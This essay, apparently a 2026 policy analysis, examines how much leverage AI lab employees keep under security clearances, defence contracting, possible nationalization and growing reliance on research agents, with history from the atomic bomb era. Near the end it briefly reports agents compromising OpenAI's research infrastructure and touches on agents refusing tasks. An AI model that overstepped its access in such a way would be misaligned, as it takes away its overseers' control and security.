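After Hiroshima the scientists could discuss the bomb's future in public, and they had far more success. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which officials had drafted with the War Department. It would have created a powerful atomic commission whose two top administrators could in some circumstances be military officers. Anyone who shared atomic information without permission could have gone to prison for up to five years.

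Representative Andrew May allowed one day of hearings. Szilard and other project scientists went to Washington to protest, and they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters and a large federation of trade unions supported their campaign, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May agreed to another day of hearings, and Truman later withdrew his support for the bill. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

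The scientists deserve only part of the credit for civilian control. Policymakers already expected a largely civilian commission to take over after the war, according to the Department of Energy, so the dispute was mainly about how much influence the military would keep. The armed forces still got a liaison committee, and the president could order the commission to hand over weapons. The scientists' request was also easier to grant than the one in July 1945, when they had wanted the president to hold back a weapon in wartime.

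Senior scientists again disagreed with many of the laboratory staff over the May-Johnson bill. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, but many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it. The government had consulted only the senior group in June 1945, but in October the others could take their case to Congress and the public.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

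The 1946 act also required an investigation of a person's character, associations and loyalty before they could be cleared to receive secret information. The commission then had to determine that giving them the information would "not endanger the common defense or security".

Oppenheimer became the best-known person to lose a security clearance. In 1949 he had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition eight years earlier, set out the charges in a letter. They covered both Oppenheimer's old left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

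Groves had known about many of those associations when he cleared Oppenheimer in 1943. At the 1954 hearing, he testified that under his interpretation of the new law, he could no longer take a person's usefulness into account, as he had during the war. If there was a reasonable possibility of danger, he said, "I don't care how important the man is." He would therefore not clear Oppenheimer again.

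The commission revoked the clearance that June, which ended Oppenheimer's government career. He died in 1967. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision, citing evidence of "the bias and unfairness of the process", as the encyclopedia article *Oppenheimer security hearing* records.

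## Staff leverage under classified work, nationalization and automated research

The US government already buys finished AI models and runs them on classified networks. It could go further by becoming a lab's main customer, which would turn the lab into a defence contractor, or by taking ownership or direct control, as the Army had over Los Alamos. Employees could still resign in all three cases, but secrecy would leave fewer of them able to object or to tell anyone what they knew. AI agents are also taking over part of the research, which may make researchers easier to replace.

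### Selling a finished model for classified use

OpenAI and Google already sell their models for classified work. Most of their income still comes from other customers, and nobody needs a clearance to train the models. Rival labs still want their researchers, who can leave as easily as they could before the contracts.

A researcher who opposes military use cannot withhold work from the Pentagon without withholding it from everyone else, because the same model serves hospitals and armies. The engineers who install the model on a classified network can refuse just that task, but there are few of them, and a lab can hire others who want the job.

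Classified work limits employees' ability to object (voice) more than their ability to leave (exit). As at Google, employees can object to a classified contract's wording but seldom to a particular use, because the lab itself may not see how its products are used. Employees also may not know all the government's rules for those products. In October 2026 the Trump administration had still not published its framework for AI models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who had access to it among the unknowns.

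Only people with clearances can learn what happens on the classified side, and they have the most to lose by talking about it.

### Who can get a clearance

Presidents set most of the rules on clearances. *Executive Order 12968* (Clinton, 1995) limits them to US citizens whose history "affirmatively indicates loyalty to the United States" and shows qualities such as honesty and sound judgment. Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A cleared person must also need the specific information for their work, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and consent to investigators obtaining certain bank, credit and travel records if suspicions arise. That consent lasts until three years after the access ends.

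The exception for non-citizens is narrow. An agency with compelling reasons can give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a specific project, if investigators can check the previous ten years of that person's life. The person may see only material at a level the United States would release to their country. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, the government must generally also show that nobody with a clearance is available. A British or Canadian researcher might qualify, since both countries share intelligence with the United States, but a Chinese researcher almost certainly would not.

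Citizens can also fail to get a clearance. Guidelines from 2017 list thirteen areas of concern, including foreign influence, debt, alcohol, criminal conduct and careless handling of protected information. According to Open Casebook, drug use is a key screen, and this could exclude people who used cannabis legally under California law. Lawful protest is not on the list, but decisions are often opaque. An employee who failed to get a clearance after signing a petition would find it hard to learn whether the petition was a reason.

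Clearance requirements make an engineer harder to replace. In late 2024, even the fastest 90 percent of new Top Secret cases took about eight months on average. A lab cannot prepare for resignations by clearing its whole workforce in advance, because Clinton's order forbids agencies to approve more people than they need. When a cleared engineer quits, the lab must find someone who already has a clearance, wait for a new one, or persuade the agency to grant temporary access, which the order allows in exceptional circumstances. The engineer can easily find similar work elsewhere, because agencies generally accept one another's clearances.

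The company needs a clearance of its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and its senior managers usually need personal clearances. Officials also examine whether foreigners own, control or could influence the company. They may accept a small foreign shareholding if the board formally agrees to keep the investor away from classified work. If foreigners control the company, officials may demand that cleared American citizens run the sensitive part. These requirements mean that the managers who negotiate a classified contract are people the customer has approved and can later disqualify.

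### Can an employee challenge a refusal?

Courts seldom help someone who loses a clearance. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine refit base in Washington State because the Navy denied him a clearance. The court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial.

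Lower courts have extended *Egan* to other cases. In *Dorfmont v. Brown*, a woman argued that the Pentagon had denied her due process when it revoked her clearance. The federal appeals court that covers California relied on *Egan* to rule against her. In another case, an employee of a US mapping and intelligence agency said that it had revoked his clearance for unconstitutional reasons. The judge ruled that reviewing the revocation was "flatly prohibited by Egan", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is “Prohibited”* (2012).

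Some read Egan more narrowly. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argued that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended and that the court strayed into presidential power. If Fisher is right, Congress could pass a law giving employees a right of review. Judges also disagree about whether Egan blocks constitutional claims, such as a complaint that officials punished someone for speaking. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the 2026 opinion against Anthropic, had earlier been sceptical of using Egan to block such claims.

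For now, an agency can end a person's classified work without having to defend its reasons to a judge. The lab then does not have to fire the employee and can truthfully say that they are no longer eligible for the job.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff and wants to know how many could do classified work. All the percentages here are invented.

| Condition | Share who meet it | Staff remaining |
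|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | – | 1,000 |
| US citizens | 50% | 500 |
| Willing to do the work | 80% | 400 |
| Able to get a clearance | 90% | 360 |

The law excludes 540 people, 500 for their citizenship and 40 for their backgrounds, while only 100 citizens refuse. If every citizen were willing, 450 people could do the work, still less than half the lab's staff. Hiring more Americans would help more. If citizens made up 70 percent of the staff and the other shares stayed the same, 504 people could do the work.

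The problem is worse when the work needs every member of a small team of experts. If each person has a 36 percent chance of meeting all three conditions, and the chances are independent, the chance that everyone on a team of three meets them is about 5 percent. The lab may have hundreds of eligible engineers and still lack the one group that knows how to fix a failing training run.

A defence official could reply that the lab does not need those people. The 360 eligible staff are far more than enough to supply a finished model, because a few dozen cleared engineers can install it, connect it to military systems and keep it running while the other staff train the next version on ordinary networks. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon in roughly this way, with cloud companies hosting the model and outside teams testing it.

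The reply is right about finished models, but the limit applies to research and training, for instance if the Pentagon wants a model trained on classified intelligence, or if the government classifies a lab's training methods, as US law already does with nuclear weapon designs. A similar rule for frontier AI would stop 640 of the 1,000 staff from doing their present jobs. The government would then have to delay the research, relax its clearance rules or do without most of the team, and each choice would give the remaining specialists more leverage.

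Even a customer that wants only finished models depends on uncleared researchers in the long run, because models soon become outdated.

### Reporting wrongdoing on classified work

Employees of defence contractors and subcontractors have their own whistleblower law, 10 U.S.C. 4701. It forbids an employer to punish them for reporting what they reasonably believe is evidence of:

- a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract;
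- gross mismanagement of the contract, or gross waste of Pentagon money;
- an abuse of authority relating to the contract;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Employees can report to a member or committee of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, a court, or a manager whose job is to investigate misconduct. An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. If that brings no remedy within 210 days, the employee can sue in federal court, a right the employer cannot remove by contract.

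The law creates no new right to share classified information, even with people on that list. An engineer could tell her manager in general terms that something was wrong, but could give the classified details only to someone authorized to receive them. An inspector general's office with cleared investigators is the safest choice. Contractors for intelligence agencies can also take an urgent concern to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general.

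Section 4701 does not protect disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities. One such agency is the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon and uses Anthropic's Mythos model. A separate law forbids retaliation against intelligence contractors' staff, but employees cannot sue under it and must rely on officials to enforce it.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, an engineer who finds a use morally appalling may have no violation to report. For example, an agency might combine commercially purchased data into profiles of Americans, which is probably lawful. She would have to argue that this was an abuse of authority, and an inspector general could reasonably disagree.

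An employee who told a newspaper about classified work, such as an American programme comparable to the Israeli one on Microsoft's servers, could go to prison. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years for each count of giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it, and courts do not accept the public interest as a defence. Daniel Hale, who had worked for a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, received 45 months in 2021 for giving a reporter documents about drone strikes.

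The risk continues after staff leave, because an employer cannot lift a clearance holder's lifelong duty to protect secrets. OpenAI, by contrast, could release former staff from its old exit agreements.

Whistleblowers can also lose their clearances. Another federal law forbids officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, but whistleblowers must rely mainly on appeals inside the government to enforce it. A whistleblower might therefore win her job back under Section 4701 but still lack the clearance she needs to do it.

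### Becoming mainly a defence contractor

A lab that earned most of its revenue from the government could hardly refuse it anything important. For example, a hypothetical lab might earn $7 billion of its $10 billion annual revenue from the Pentagon and risk losing all $7 billion if it refused a disputed term. If losing a key employee costs $50 million, as in the earlier model, management would refuse the term only if it expected more than 140 key people to leave over it. If clearances made these people harder to replace and doubled that cost, the threshold would fall to 70, which is still a large number of key people to organize.

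The public would have less influence too. Customers who cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions probably did more than staff to change OpenAI's contract in 2026. A company with few consumers faces no such boycott, so its employees lose their most useful allies.

The workforce would also change. Applicants who opposed military work would stay away, existing objectors would gradually leave, and the lab would favour people who could get clearances. After a few years its staff might object to very little, even if the lab pressured no one. Palantir, for example, has long been open about its defence work, so people who dislike it have had good reason to apply elsewhere.

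Those who stayed would speak more carefully. Contractors with clearances must run programmes to detect insider threats and must report adverse information about cleared employees to the government. In 2025, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, imagined a secure government AI project and expected it to use continuous vetting and behavioural monitoring. An employee who knows that security staff may read angry messages about a contract will hesitate to start a petition, even though such messages are not evidence of spying.

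Some staff would still object despite this pressure. Cleared engineers understand military systems and may object more precisely than outsiders to an unreliable weapon or an unlawful order. Officials also have more reason to listen to people who share their aims. Such staff would be better placed to correct how the military uses AI than to stop the lab from supplying it.

No leading lab has yet gone this far, but the government's influence already extends well beyond individual contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that companies were developing secret safety measures with the White House and pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

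### What the state can compel

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explained that the government's power under the act depended on what it demanded. He thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, the act's main power of compulsion. Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require a company to perform defence contracts before any others.

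Moving the Pentagon to the front of the queue for Claude would be a fairly ordinary use of that power. Making Anthropic retrain Claude without its restrictions would be a harder case. The government could argue that it was ordering a product the company already made, while Anthropic could answer that it had never sold an unrestricted model and that having to fill government orders first does not oblige it to create a new product. President Biden had used the act to make AI developers report on their work, which weakens any claim that it does not cover AI at all. The courts never settled the matter because, as Lawfare reported, the administration apparently dropped the threat and chose the supply chain designation instead.

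The act does not stop a company's employees from quitting, whatever it can require of the company itself. Title I expressly excludes "contracts of employment". The Thirteenth Amendment also bans involuntary servitude, and American courts do not order people to keep working for an employer. California does not enforce most agreements that stop someone from joining a competitor. The government could therefore order a lab to build a model and find that the people able to build it had left. The act punishes wilful disobedience, so managers who tried and failed for lack of staff would have a defence.

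An order would still weaken the staff's position. Employees can persuade managers to refuse a contract, but managers who face criminal penalties can say they have no choice. The staff would then need to persuade the government, which does not lose revenue when a researcher resigns.

Congress could go further and draft researchers. It has the power to draft people into military service, and the United States has a standby plan for drafting health workers in an emergency. Nothing comparable exists for AI researchers, and although they would be easy to conscript, it would be hard to get inventive work from them against their will. The government has more practical ways to press foreign staff, such as refusing to renew their visas.

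### Under state ownership or control

A president probably could not seize a lab without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. If Congress authorized a seizure, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners a fair price. Many employees own shares, so the payment could make them rich and leave them freer to resign than they were before the government took over.

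Lab staff's options short of resigning would depend on who employed them. Federal employees may not strike, and those who do can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year and a day. In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who ignored his order to return to work. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept a reduced service running, although rebuilding the workforce took years. Reagan could accept that disruption, and few AI labs employ as many researchers as he fired.

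The ban covers refusing to work while keeping the job, so a federal researcher could still resign. But a mass resignation like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023, if meant to change a government decision, might resemble a strike closely enough for officials to threaten prosecution. That threat alone could deter people from joining.

The state might prefer not to employ the researchers directly, because most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, well under half of what the median engineer at Anthropic reportedly earns in pay and shares. It could instead follow the model of Los Alamos, where the government owns the laboratory but a contractor runs it and employs the scientists. The federal strike ban doesn't cover contractor employees, though a president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. Truman first used that power in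 1948, in a dispute at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory.

Temporary government control could also change employees' rights. The US government seized the coal mines in 1946 and left the companies' managers to run them. The miners struck that autumn, and the Supreme Court later treated the government as their employer and upheld a court order against the strike. A private company could not have obtained that order.

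Employees would lose much of the leverage they get from being able to quit if the state controlled every leading lab. An employee who left one would have no rival to join, and secrecy rules might forbid her to continue the research at a university. The influence of employees' objections would depend on whether officials chose to listen, as the scientists who signed Szilard's petition found in 1945. If the government took over only one lab, its competitors could hire the researchers who objected, so the state would have to treat its researchers much as a private employer does.

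### Proposals and forecasts

Support for public ownership comes from the left and the right. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the government take a 50 percent stake in AI companies. Kimball's *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) objected that this would give the state control of the companies and a reason never to let them fail. Trump administration officials were also considering a public stake, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for embracing government shareholdings. In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for a full takeover, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

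The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed all such plans and argued that every major communications technology has prompted similar calls for central control.

A government shareholding would change employees' legal position less than a takeover would. They would still work for a private company and could still strike. But the government, as the largest shareholder, would also decide who got visas and clearances. A government that wanted dividends would dislike a costly pause in development as much as any other investor, so public ownership might not make a lab as cautious as some staff hope.

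Two forecasts give staff a larger role. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that spring, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some kind of project to build human-level AI. He thought the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalization. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers, close to the 360 in the worked example, to move to a secure site.

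*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a harsher scenario. The leading lab tightens security under government pressure and sidelines or fires some foreigners, people it considers politically suspect, and people sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears will become whistleblowers. The scenario is fiction, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in a dispute about speaking freely. But security officers do look for people who might disclose secrets, and someone who has publicly promised to warn the world about AI fits that description.

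By December 2026 the government owned none of the leading labs but controlled some of their decisions. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the partners who received their strongest cybersecurity models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

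Rules on staff could change just as abruptly. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* pointed out that neither Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security nor the accompanying executive order mentioned export controls. But the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's foreign staff that same month. A foreign researcher deciding whether to join a lab cannot tell from published policy what work will be open to them a year later.

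### When agents do the research

Staff have leverage because they are hard to replace, but AI agents are starting to do some of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, estimated that agents inside the company completed without human intervention 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

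Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at three-quarters of the complex coding for systems that serve models to users. An engineer who monitors training runs is therefore easier to replace than one who builds serving systems. A classified deployment needs engineers who can build those systems.

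OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, which is about what a well-paid engineer costs. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. This implies that a team with agents could lose two-fifths of its members and still do about as well as the full team would without agents, not that 40 percent of the staff are redundant. A walkout on that scale would cancel out the agents' contribution, which would be painful for a lab but far less serious than the collapse that OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

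Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though Claude supplied some of the ratings used in the calculation. METR, an outside evaluator, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Other outsiders cannot check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

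Automation reduces some employees' leverage more than others'. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, noted that the tasks hardest to automate would become the important bottlenecks. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a model. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene at least once. If a researcher with good judgment can direct fifty agents, losing that researcher leaves all fifty idle until someone else takes over.

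Automated research could shift leverage from mass petitions to a handful of senior researchers. In the earlier model, losing an ordinary employee costs the lab $2 million and losing a key one costs $50 million. Suppose agents reduce the first figure to $600,000 and raise the second to $100 million. If refusing a $200 million contract carried no penalty, the lab would now need to expect at least 334 ordinary departures before it refused, up from 101. The number of key departures needed would fall from five to three.

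Those few might not use their leverage. They are the best paid, they often own the most shares, and many are close to the executives whose decisions they would have to oppose. Alex Turner tried to get one such person, Jeff Dean, to confront Google, but the attempt produced no known threat to resign.

Their advantage may also be temporary. OpenAI's researchers sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans, but said that the company's Codex agents had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas. If agents learn to choose good research directions, the leverage of these few staff will fall too. *AI 2027* describes a lab at that stage, where most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful.

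People who secure and monitor the agents may keep their leverage longer. On 20 July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. Training fell sharply until teams adapted. A lab that relies on agents needs people it trusts to say when the agents are safe to run, and it could not easily ignore those people if they refused together. It could work around a narrower refusal, such as one covering a single model. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power this freed.

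Automation could also loosen the eligibility limit. Agents have no nationality, so a government that wanted to keep foreign researchers away from classified training could replace some of them with agents directed by cleared Americans. In the worked example, if agents doubled what each of the 360 eligible staff could do, they could do as much as 720 people do now. The lab would still lack the excluded specialists' expertise, but it would have less need to ask the government for exceptions.

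Agents can refuse tasks, as Claude has done with some government users, but the company that trains them can try to train the refusals away. Agents also do not resign or talk to reporters outside work. With fewer people on each project, fewer could testify about it. As a partial substitute, Anthropic plans in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. On classified projects, those evaluators would need clearances too, which the government could revoke.
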